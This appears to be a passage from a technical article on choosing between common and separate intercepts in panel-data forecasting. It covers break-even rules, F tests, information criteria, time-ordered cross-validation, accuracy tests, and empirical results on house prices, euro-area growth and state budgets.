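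Both results can be true because the average gives the most weight to the most volatile series. For example, one category might have an MSFE of 100 and nine others an MSFE of 1. A method that reduces the first by 10% and doubles the other nine lowers the total from 109 to 108, even though it is worse for nine of the ten categories. Volatile series also gain the most from pooling, because a high noise variance raises the break-even point. An average of raw squared errors therefore tends to favour a common intercept. Dividing each series' MSFE by that of a benchmark before averaging would give every series the same weight, and might change which method does better.

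The results for house prices conflict less. Pooling beat individual regressions in 61% of areas, and fixed effects did so in 59%. Both were significantly better in about 60 areas and significantly worse in fewer than ten.

Pooling is also risky for a single series. In the consumer-price panel, it was the best method for a fifth of the categories and the worst for two fifths. Fixed effects was not the best for any category, but it was the worst for only 17%. A statistician responsible for one category could reasonably choose fixed effects even though its average MSFE is slightly higher.

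Empirical Bayes looks much safer. It beat the individual regressions for 94% of metropolitan areas and 98% of price categories and was almost never the worst method. Pesaran and colleagues recommend it, along with forecast combinations, mainly for this reason. The case for it is weaker on average MSFE alone, because it ranked first for house prices but behind all three common-slope methods for consumer prices.

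That safety is partly arithmetic, because a weighted average of two forecasts can't have a larger squared error than the worse of the two if the weights are between 0 and 1. A combination with a constant weight can therefore never be the worst method in a table that includes both of its component forecasts. The weights here vary over time, so that result isn't guaranteed, but the arithmetic still largely explains the zeros in the "worst" columns. The comparison with individual regressions is better evidence for combining. The version with a weight for each series was significantly more accurate than individual regressions for 240 of the 362 areas and 137 of the 187 categories, and was never significantly less accurate.

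### Growth in the euro area

*Nowcasting and aggregation* predicts GDP growth in 19 euro-area countries and combines the results into a forecast for the whole area. It compares a pooled regression, a more flexible panel version, and a full regression for each country. Both panel versions have one common intercept, and the flexible one only lets each country have its own coefficients on past growth. The country regressions let the intercept and all the slopes differ at once, so the study doesn't show what separate intercepts would do on their own.

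It is still useful as a warning about test periods. The table gives root mean squared errors at the end of the quarter, relative to a regression that uses only euro-area totals. The country weights come from fitting past euro-area growth.

| Test period | Pooled | Common intercept, country-specific lags | Separate regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2022 | 0.663 | 0.665 | 0.835 |
| 2016–2019 | 2.168 | 1.835 | 0.743 |

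Over the full period, pooling's MSFE was 37% lower than that of separate regressions, but before the pandemic it was more than eight times as high. (These figures use squared ratios because the table reports root MSFEs.) The full-period result is weak evidence about normal times, because the 12 quarters from 2020 on account for 99.8% of the benchmark's total squared error. A few extreme quarters dominate this comparison, just as one firm dominates the direct price-earnings forecasts.

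The paper describes the version with country-specific lags as generally better than the pooled one. This was true before the pandemic, when that version had the lower error in 10 of the 12 combinations of forecast horizon and weighting scheme, but not over the full period, when it had the lower error in only 4.

The common intercept may explain why pooling did so badly before 2020. The pooled regression fits all 19 countries equally, but the large countries dominate the euro-area total. If the intercept is too high or too low for the large countries, the errors don't cancel when the forecaster adds the countries up. The results for France, Germany, Italy and Spain fit this explanation. A pooled regression for just these four countries had a relative error of 0.820 before the pandemic, close to the 0.807 from separate regressions. This evidence is only suggestive, however, because wrong slopes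 for the large countries could have caused the same pattern.

The results for individual countries show the same pattern. Before the pandemic, the pooled forecast at the end of the quarter had a lower error than the country's own regression in only 5 of the 19 countries: Estonia, Ireland, Lithuania, Portugal and Slovenia. Its root mean squared error was 2.5 times that of the country's own regression in France and twice as high in Spain. But over the full period, pooling had the lower error in about three quarters of the comparisons across countries and horizons.

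The simulations in *Nowcasting and aggregation* show more clearly how the number of candidate predictors affects the choice. They vary the intercepts and one slope together, and the target is the average outcome over all units. This table gives the MSFE of individual LASSO regressions divided by that of a pooled one, for 20 units with normal errors, so values above 1 mean pooling was more accurate.

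| Standard deviation of intercepts and slopes | T = 35, 50 predictors | T = 100, 50 predictors | T = 35, 500 predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.524 | 1.144 | 1.684 |
| 0.2 | 1.172 | 0.916 | 1.386 |
| 0.4 | 1.060 | 0.799 | 1.248 |
| 0.6 | 0.940 | 0.724 | 1.108 |
| 0.8 | 0.881 | 0.639 | 1.042 |

With 50 predictors and 35 periods, individual regressions overtake the pooled regression at a standard deviation between 0.4 and 0.6. With 100 periods, they are ahead at 0.2. With 500 predictors and 35 periods, the pooled regression forecasts better at every standard deviation in the table. Each individual LASSO must pick out the one useful predictor among 500 from 35 observations, whereas the pooled LASSO can use 700 observations. This advantage comes from sharing the slopes, so a fixed-effects regression would keep most of it.

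### State budgets and neural networks

*Panel Machine Learning with Mixed-Frequency Data*, a paper from the Montreal research centre CIRANO, forecasts the budgets of US states. It finds that neural networks with embeddings consistently beat linear and other non-linear methods, especially when trained on all the states together. The gains were largest for volatile series such as expenditures and deficits.

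An embedding gives each category, such as a state, a short list of numbers that the network learns along with its other parameters and uses as inputs. These numbers can raise or lower all of a state's forecasts, as a separate intercept does, and can also change how the forecasts respond to the predictors. States with similar numbers get similar forecasts, so an embedding also partly resembles grouped intercepts.

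The winning networks pool the data but let the states differ, which agrees with the evidence for methods between the two extremes. But the result is hard to use for choosing an intercept, because an embedding changes levels and responses together, and a neural network differs from a linear regression in many other ways. A cleaner test would compare the same network with and without an embedding that could only shift the level.

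### Do the winners fit the break-even rule?

The next table lists the direct comparisons of a common intercept with separate ones. The margin is the percentage by which the more accurate method's MSFE was lower than the other's. The simulation results are for predictors one standard deviation from their means.

| Study | N | T | Lower MSFE | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babii and colleagues, direct | 210 | 25–66 quarters | Fixed-effects | 8.9% |
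| Same, without Crown Castle | 209 | 25–66 quarters | Pooled | 0.6% |
| Same, components, all firms | 210 | 25–66 quarters | Pooled | 0.4% |
| Pesaran and colleagues, house prices | 362 | 60 quarters | Pooled | 1.7% |
| Same, consumer prices | 187 | 60 months | Pooled | 0.6% |
| Same, simulation, intercepts only | 100 | 20 | Pooled | 1.1% |
| | 100 | 50 | Fixed-effects | 6.9% |
| | 100 | 100 | Fixed-effects | 8.7% |
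| Same, simulation, strong slope differences | 100 | 20 | Pooled | 24% |
| | 100 | 50 | Pooled | 5.5% |
| | 100 | 100 | Fixed-effects | 2.0% |

A common intercept forecast better even with 60 periods of data. Under the rule, this requires the variation in intercepts that the predictors don't explain to be less than 1/60, or 1.7%, of the noise variance. That is plausible for growth rates, because house prices in two cities can differ greatly in level while rising at similar average rates. The regressions also include lagged outcomes, which absorb some of the remaining differences. A common intercept also did better in Cornejo and Sosa-Escudero's forecasts of firms' debt ratios, another persistent series.

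The MSFE gaps between the two regressions give a rough estimate of the leftover intercept variance. If the slopes are equally good in both regressions, the fixed-effects MSFE minus the pooled one is σ²/T minus this variance. For house prices, the gap is 1.7% of the MSFE, which is all the error that estimating separate intercepts adds at T = 60, so the leftover variance must be close to zero. For consumer prices, the leftover variance is about 1.1% of the noise variance, which implies a break-even length of around 90 months. For the direct price-earnings forecasts without Crown Castle, σ²/T averages 2.4% of the noise variance over the test period. The leftover variance is then about 1.7%, and the break-even length is nearly 60 quarters.

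These estimates come from the forecast errors, so they can't confirm the rule. To test it properly, a researcher would have to estimate the intercept variance from the training data, predict which method will forecast better, and then check the test period. Neither study does this. The results could still have contradicted the rule, though, because it implies that separate intercepts should never do worse than a single intercept by more than σ²/T, however similar the units are. All the real panels in the table are within that limit, with house prices right at it.

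In the simulations with strong slope differences, separate intercepts raised the MSFE by more than the σ²/T limit. At T = 20 the limit would be 5%, but the fixed-effects MSFE was 32% above the pooled one. A forecaster whose series differ greatly in persistence therefore can't rely on this limit.

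## Choosing a specification on your own data

A forecaster can estimate the quantities in the break-even rule from her own panel and then check the result against later data:

1. Fit the pooled and fixed-effects regressions by least squares with the same predictors, and estimate the noise and intercept variances from the residuals.
2. Compute the break-even length and compare it with T.
3. Fit pooled, fixed-effects and shrunken versions with the LASSO, tuning λ separately for each.
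4. Use all three to forecast later periods from earlier ones, and compare their errors.
5. Check whether a few series or periods drive the result, then refit the chosen version on all the data.

The running example is a panel of 200 firms over 20 quarters, with a noise variance of 1. The calculations leave out estimation error in the slopes, which is small with 4,000 observations and few predictors.

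### Estimating the two variances

Without predictors, the average variance of firms' outcomes around their own means estimates σ². The variance of the firms' averages ȳ_i estimates σ_α² + σ²/T, so subtracting σ²/T, as for the shrinkage weight, gives an estimate of σ_α². Suppose T = 20 and the two variances are 1 and 0.08. Noise accounts for 1/20 = 0.05 of the 0.08, which leaves an estimated intercept variance of 0.03.

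Without that subtraction, the estimate would average at least σ²/T even for identical firms, so the rule would favour separate intercepts in most panels.

With predictors, the same information is in the sums of squared residuals of the two regressions, RSS_P for pooled and RSS_FE for fixed effects. With s slopes,

σ̂² = RSS_FE / [N(T − 1) − s]

F = (RSS_P − RSS_FE) / [(N − 1)σ̂²]

σ̂_α² = σ̂²(F − 1)/T

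break-even length = T/(F − 1).

F is the usual statistic for testing whether all intercepts are equal. In the example it is 1.6, so the intercept variance is 0.03 and the break-even length is 33 quarters. The best shrinkage weight is 1 − 1/F, or 0.375. These are the expected losses:

| Forecast | Excess MSFE | Total MSFE |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.030 | 1.030 |
| Fixed-effects | 0.050 | 1.050 |
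| Shrunken intercepts | 0.019 | 1.019 |

The σ̂_α² from these formulas measures the variance of only the part of the intercepts that the pooled regression can't predict, which is what the rule needs. In the earlier advertising example, the true intercept variance was 0.1 and the intercepts' correlation with advertising was 0.7. The noise-corrected spread of the fixed-effects intercepts would give a break-even length of 10 periods, which is too short. At T = 20, F would be about 2.02, which gives the correct length of 19.6 periods.

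With 50 candidate predictors, the analyst can run both LASSOs first, then give both regressions every predictor that either LASSO keeps. If the regressions had different predictors, F would mix the effect of the intercepts with the effect of the slopes.

*Leave-out estimation of variance components* (2018) addresses the same problem without assuming that all firms are equally noisy. For the model without predictors, its method amounts to multiplying each outcome by the average of the same firm's other outcomes. Noise in different quarters is unrelated, so on average only the squared intercept remains. Subtracting the overall average from the outcomes first gives a variance instead. The paper shows that this method is unbiased even with two periods. An ordinary jackknife, which recomputes the estimate with one observation left out at a time, overcorrects by σ²/[T(T − 1)]. The overcorrection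 is only 0.003 at T = 20, but at T = 2 it is as large as the original bias.

The break-even length of 33 quarters is uncertain. If intercepts and errors are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the intercept variance runs from 0.016 to 0.049, so the break-even length could be anywhere from 20 to 63 quarters. With 20 firms instead of 200, the same F would give an interval from zero to 0.12. In a small panel, the estimate is rarely precise enough to decide between one intercept and many, which is a good reason to shrink the intercepts.

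Persistent errors can make the estimate badly wrong. If every firm has the same intercept but errors have a correlation of 0.5 from one quarter to the next, F would still be about 3.1 at T = 20, because a firm's average includes long runs of good or bad quarters. The formula would give a break-even length of 10 quarters, but the fixed-effects forecast would have an MSFE of 1.04, against 1.00 for pooling. The analyst should therefore add lagged outcomes until the residuals show little correlation over time. The lags introduce Nickell bias, which raises the break-even F from 2 to about 2.3 if T = 20 and the true slope on the lag is 0.5.

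### Why the F test answers another question

On average, F is about

1 + Tσ_α²/σ².

F is near 1 if the intercepts are identical. At break-even, Tσ_α² equals σ², so F is near 2. But the usual test compares F with the value it would exceed by chance in 5% of panels with equal intercepts. For 200 firms and 20 quarters, that critical value is only 1.18. An F of 1.18 implies an intercept variance of 0.009, at which a common intercept would add less than a fifth as much to the MSFE as separate ones would.

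In the example, F = 1.6 has a p-value below one in a million, so the intercepts certainly differ, but the pooled forecast is still better than the fixed-effects one. This conflict gets worse in larger panels because the critical value falls, to about 1.08 with 1,000 firms, while the break-even value stays at 2. With 10 firms the critical value is 1.93, so the standard test gives nearly the right answer, but only by coincidence.

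A forecaster who wants a formal test can take as the null hypothesis that separate intercepts and a common one forecast equally well. If the intercepts are normally distributed, F/2 then has the distribution that F has when all intercepts are equal. For this panel, the forecaster can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that separate intercepts forecast at least as well as a common one if F is below 1.68, and the hypothesis that a common intercept forecasts at least as well as separate ones if F is above 2.35. The example's F of 1.6 is just low enough to favour pooling.

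Orme and Yamagata (2006) showed in *The asymptotic distribution of the F-test statistic for individual effects* that the standard F-test remains valid with many units and few periods. They also found that it detects intercepts correlated with the predictors better than a random-effects test does. When noise variances differ, the statistic needs a simple linear adjustment, which they derived in *A Heteroskedasticity-Robust F-Test Statistic for Individual Effects* (2014). The adjustment matters for the p-value, but the break-even estimate doesn't need it in a balanced panel, because the average of F is still about 1 + Tσ_α²/σ², where σ² is now the average noise variance.

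### What information criteria do with N intercepts

Information criteria add a penalty for each parameter to the average squared residual. Babii and colleagues use versions that divide this average by σ̂², with a penalty per parameter of 2/(NT) for the Akaike criterion (AIC) and log(NT)/(NT) for the BIC.

Moving from one intercept to N adds N − 1 parameters. By the definition of F, it also lowers the scaled average squared residual by F(N − 1)/(NT). The factor (N − 1)/(NT) is on both sides and cancels, so the rules are simple:

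- AIC chooses separate intercepts if F > 2.
- BIC chooses separate intercepts if F > log(NT), which is 8.3 here.

Since F averages 1 + Tσ_α²/σ², the AIC condition is Tσ_α² > σ², the same as the break-even rule. The BIC condition is Tσ_α² > (log(NT) − 1)σ², or 7.3σ² in the example. With σ_α² = 0.03, AIC would typically select separate intercepts after 33 quarters and BIC after about 340. At 340 quarters, the fixed-effects loss would be a tenth of the pooled loss.

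The corrected AIC (AICc) applies a penalty of 2/(NT − df − 1) per parameter, where df is the total number of parameters. Its threshold is F = 2.1 at T = 20 and F = 2.5 at T = 5, so it slightly favours pooling in short panels.

These thresholds hold only if both specifications use the same σ̂², preferably the one from the fixed-effects regression. Dividing each regression's squared residuals by its own variance estimate nearly eliminates the differences in fit. The penalty for extra parameters then determines the result, and the common-intercept specification has the lower AIC however much the firms differ.

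The number of intercepts matters when AIC or BIC compares the two specifications, but not when it chooses λ within one of them, because the criterion adds the same amount for the N intercepts at every λ. Cross-validation has the better record for choosing λ. In the fixed-effects simulations of Babii and colleagues with 25 units and 50 periods, AIC and AICc both led to an MSFE of 1.28, compared with 1.20 for cross-validation. It is sensible to use F or AIC as a quick check on the intercepts and cross-validation to choose λ.

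### Which observations to hold out

For cross-validation, an analyst can divide a panel into parts, called folds, by firm, by quarter or at random, and the choice can reverse the ranking of the two regressions. These are the expected scores in the example:

| What the analyst holds out | Fixed-effects | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters 11–20, each predicted from earlier quarters | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| A random fifth of all firm-quarters | 1.06 | 1.03 |
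| A fifth of the firms, with their own averages subtracted | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| A fifth of the firms, with the average intercept | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| *True MSFE for quarter 21* | *1.05* | *1.03* |

If the analyst holds out whole firms, those firms have no estimated intercepts, so she has to supply them. If she subtracts each firm's own average, that average includes the outcomes she is trying to predict, and the fixed-effects score falls below the noise variance. If she uses the average intercept instead, the pooled and fixed-effects regressions get the same score, whatever the true intercepts are. Neither score includes the error from estimating an intercept.

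You can still tune λ within each specification using folds made of firms, because λ applies to the slopes. Babii and colleagues use five such folds. But the held-out firms cover the same quarters as the other firms, so a macroeconomic series that happens to match a common shock in those quarters will seem to predict well. The chosen λ may then be too small to exclude it.

Folds made of random firm-quarters look harmless in the table only because the errors in the example are independent. With identical intercepts and an error correlation of 0.5, random folds give the fixed-effects regression a score of 0.96, although its true MSFE is 1.04, because the error in a held-out quarter is correlated with the errors in the quarters on either side. Lu and Su (2018), in *Determining Individual or Time Effects in Panel Data Models*, found that their jackknife criterion for choosing intercepts needs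 modifying when errors are strongly correlated over time. The criterion is meant to find the correct model, which may not forecast best in a short panel.

Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024), in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, measured the effect of such leaks in data on 3,058 US counties from 2000 to 2019. They compared sound forecasting designs with leaky ones, which either split the data without regard to time or used predictors from the same year as the outcome. For county incomes, the leaks lowered XGBoost's apparent MSFE by more than 17%. The leaks distorted results more when the economy changed suddenly. In forecasts of which counties' incomes would fall in 2009, a random forest scored 0.692 with leaks and 0.442 without, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Because the comparison combines both kinds of leak, random folds alone may distort results less.

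**Testing on later quarters** is the right design for choosing between intercepts. The analyst fits each regression to quarters 1–10 and forecasts quarter 11, then adds quarter 11 and forecasts quarter 12, and so on. At each step she must set λ, the firm averages and the shrinkage weight using only the earlier quarters. Cerqua and colleagues add that she should use only predictor values that were available at the time. Statistical offices often revise their data, so this may mean using archived versions.

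Cerqua and colleagues warn that the time-series splitters in caret (R) and scikit-learn (Python) do not suit panels. These tools follow the order of the rows, so if the rows are sorted by firm, they train on the firms at the top of the file and test on those at the bottom, rather than splitting the data by date.

Even a correct time-ordered comparison is slightly biased against separate intercepts, because the test forecasts use shorter histories than the final one will. Estimating the intercepts adds an average of 0.072 to the MSFE over quarters 11–20, but it will add only 0.05 for quarter 21. If σ_α² were 0.06, pooling would therefore do better in the test but worse in quarter 21. To correct for this, the analyst can reduce the test MSFE with separate intercepts by σ̂² times the difference between the average of 1/t over the test windows and 1/T. That difference is 0.022 here.

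### Testing whether the difference is real

With ten test quarters, the example's pooled forecasts should have an MSFE about 0.042 lower than the fixed-effects ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.013. The usual way to judge such a gap is a panel version of the Diebold–Mariano test, a standard test of equal forecast accuracy. For each test quarter, the analyst averages the difference between the two squared errors over all firms:

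R_t = average over i of (squared pooled error − squared fixed-effects error).

The test statistic is the mean of R_t divided by its standard error. With H test quarters, that standard error is the standard deviation of R_t divided by √H. If the R_t are correlated from quarter to quarter, as they often are for forecasts several quarters ahead, the standard error needs an adjustment such as the Newey–West formula that Pick and Timmermann give.

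When a shock moves many firms' differences together, the 2,000 firm-quarters are not independent, and the much smaller standard error that usually comes from treating them as independent is unreliable. If the models have no predictors, a recession that lowers all earnings equally cancels out of the comparison. But if it hits firms with high intercepts hardest, their outcomes move towards the common level, and pooling looks good for all of them at once.

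Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, simulated forecasts that were equally accurate but whose differences shared common shocks. A test that assumed independence rejected equal accuracy in 43% to 48% of samples with 10 units and in about 80% with 100, when it should have done so in 5%. Adding units raised the rejection rate because it shrank the calculated standard error but not the real uncertainty. The test based on R_t rejected in 5% to 10% of samples, with the highest rates at 10 periods.

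Most of that remaining excess comes from using the normal critical value of 1.96 with only ten test quarters. Using the t-distribution's value of 2.26 instead should bring the rate close to 5% if the R_t are independent and roughly normal.

Akgun and colleagues recommend testing whether the differences are related across units, then whether they are correlated over time, and choosing the accuracy test accordingly. A forecaster can reasonably skip the cross-unit check and always use R_t. In simulations with only local dependence between units, the R_t test detected real differences almost as often as a test designed for that case (69% versus 71% with 100 units and 10 periods).

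An overall test can also hide opposite results in different groups. Separate intercepts may help the stable firms and hurt the volatile ones by the same amount, leaving an average difference of zero. Akgun and colleagues offer a test of whether two forecasts are equally accurate within each group, but the analyst has to define the groups before looking at the errors. When they compared OECD and IMF growth forecasts for 29 countries, they found no significant difference in accuracy, either overall or when they split the countries into G7 and others. They did find one when an algorithm grouped the countries using the accuracy differences themselves. That result is weak evidence, because grouping countries this way will produce groups that differ even in noise.

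A non-significant result means that the forecaster can't tell from the test quarters which of the two regressions is more accurate, so it isn't a reason to keep a common intercept. Such a result is most likely near break-even, where shrinking the intercepts helps most.

### Failures and how to spot them

**A level shift within a series.** After a merger, a firm's earnings may move permanently to a new level. If a firm's intercept rises by 1 halfway through the 20 quarters, its average is 0.5 too low for the next forecast, which adds 0.25 to the squared error. Such a shift produces a run of forecast errors in the same direction. The analyst can average each firm's test errors and look for averages too large to be noise, though about 10 of 200 stable firms will fail a 5% test by chance. She can also refit the fixed-effects regression on recent quarters only. Discarding data should make the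 forecasts worse, so if they improve, some levels have probably moved.

**New series without history.** A fixed-effects program may drop a new firm, stop with an error or set the firm's intercept to zero. In the last case, the forecasts miss by roughly the firm's whole intercept. Overall accuracy can look fine if new firms are rare, so the analyst should score them separately. The right test for new firms is to hold out whole firms and give them the intercept that a real new firm would get. Cerqua and colleagues warn that such a test can be too optimistic if close neighbours of the held-out units stay in the estimation sample, and suggest holding out whole groups, such as all the counties in a state.

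**Series on different scales.** A common intercept and common slopes make little sense if one firm reports in millions and another in thousands. The noise variances will also differ by factors of hundreds or more, and the largest series will determine F, λ and the average MSFE. Logarithms or growth rates often solve the problem. If they don't, the analyst can divide each series by its standard deviation in the estimation sample, which also changes what a common slope means. Pick and Timmermann mention percentage errors as another option but warn that they cause problems when outcomes are near zero or change sign.

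**A few series can dominate the average.** Pooling's expected advantage in the example is 0.02 per firm, or 4 over the panel. One extra firm with an intercept 2 above the average would add 4 to the pooled total and cancel that advantage, much as a single outlier decided the direct price-earnings comparison. The analyst can sort the firms by how much each contributes to the MSFE gap and recalculate the gap without the largest few. If the sign changes, she should give those firms their own intercepts and keep the rest pooled or shrunken. She can also check the share of firms for which each method does better and, if a single bad forecast would be harmful, the largest MSFE for any firm, which Pick and Timmermann suggest as an alternative target.

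If slopes differ across firms, fixed-effects errors grow as a firm's predictors move away from their usual values. The analyst can check this by sorting the test forecasts by that distance and comparing the errors with those of individual regressions. If the histories are comfortably longer than the list of predictors, she can also compute an F statistic for equal slopes from the residuals of the fixed-effects and individual regressions. With strictly exogenous predictors, separate and common slopes forecast about equally well in ordinary quarters when F is near 2. If F is well above 2, she should let the slopes vary too, through empirical Bayes or a combination with individual forecasts, before deciding what to do about the intercepts.
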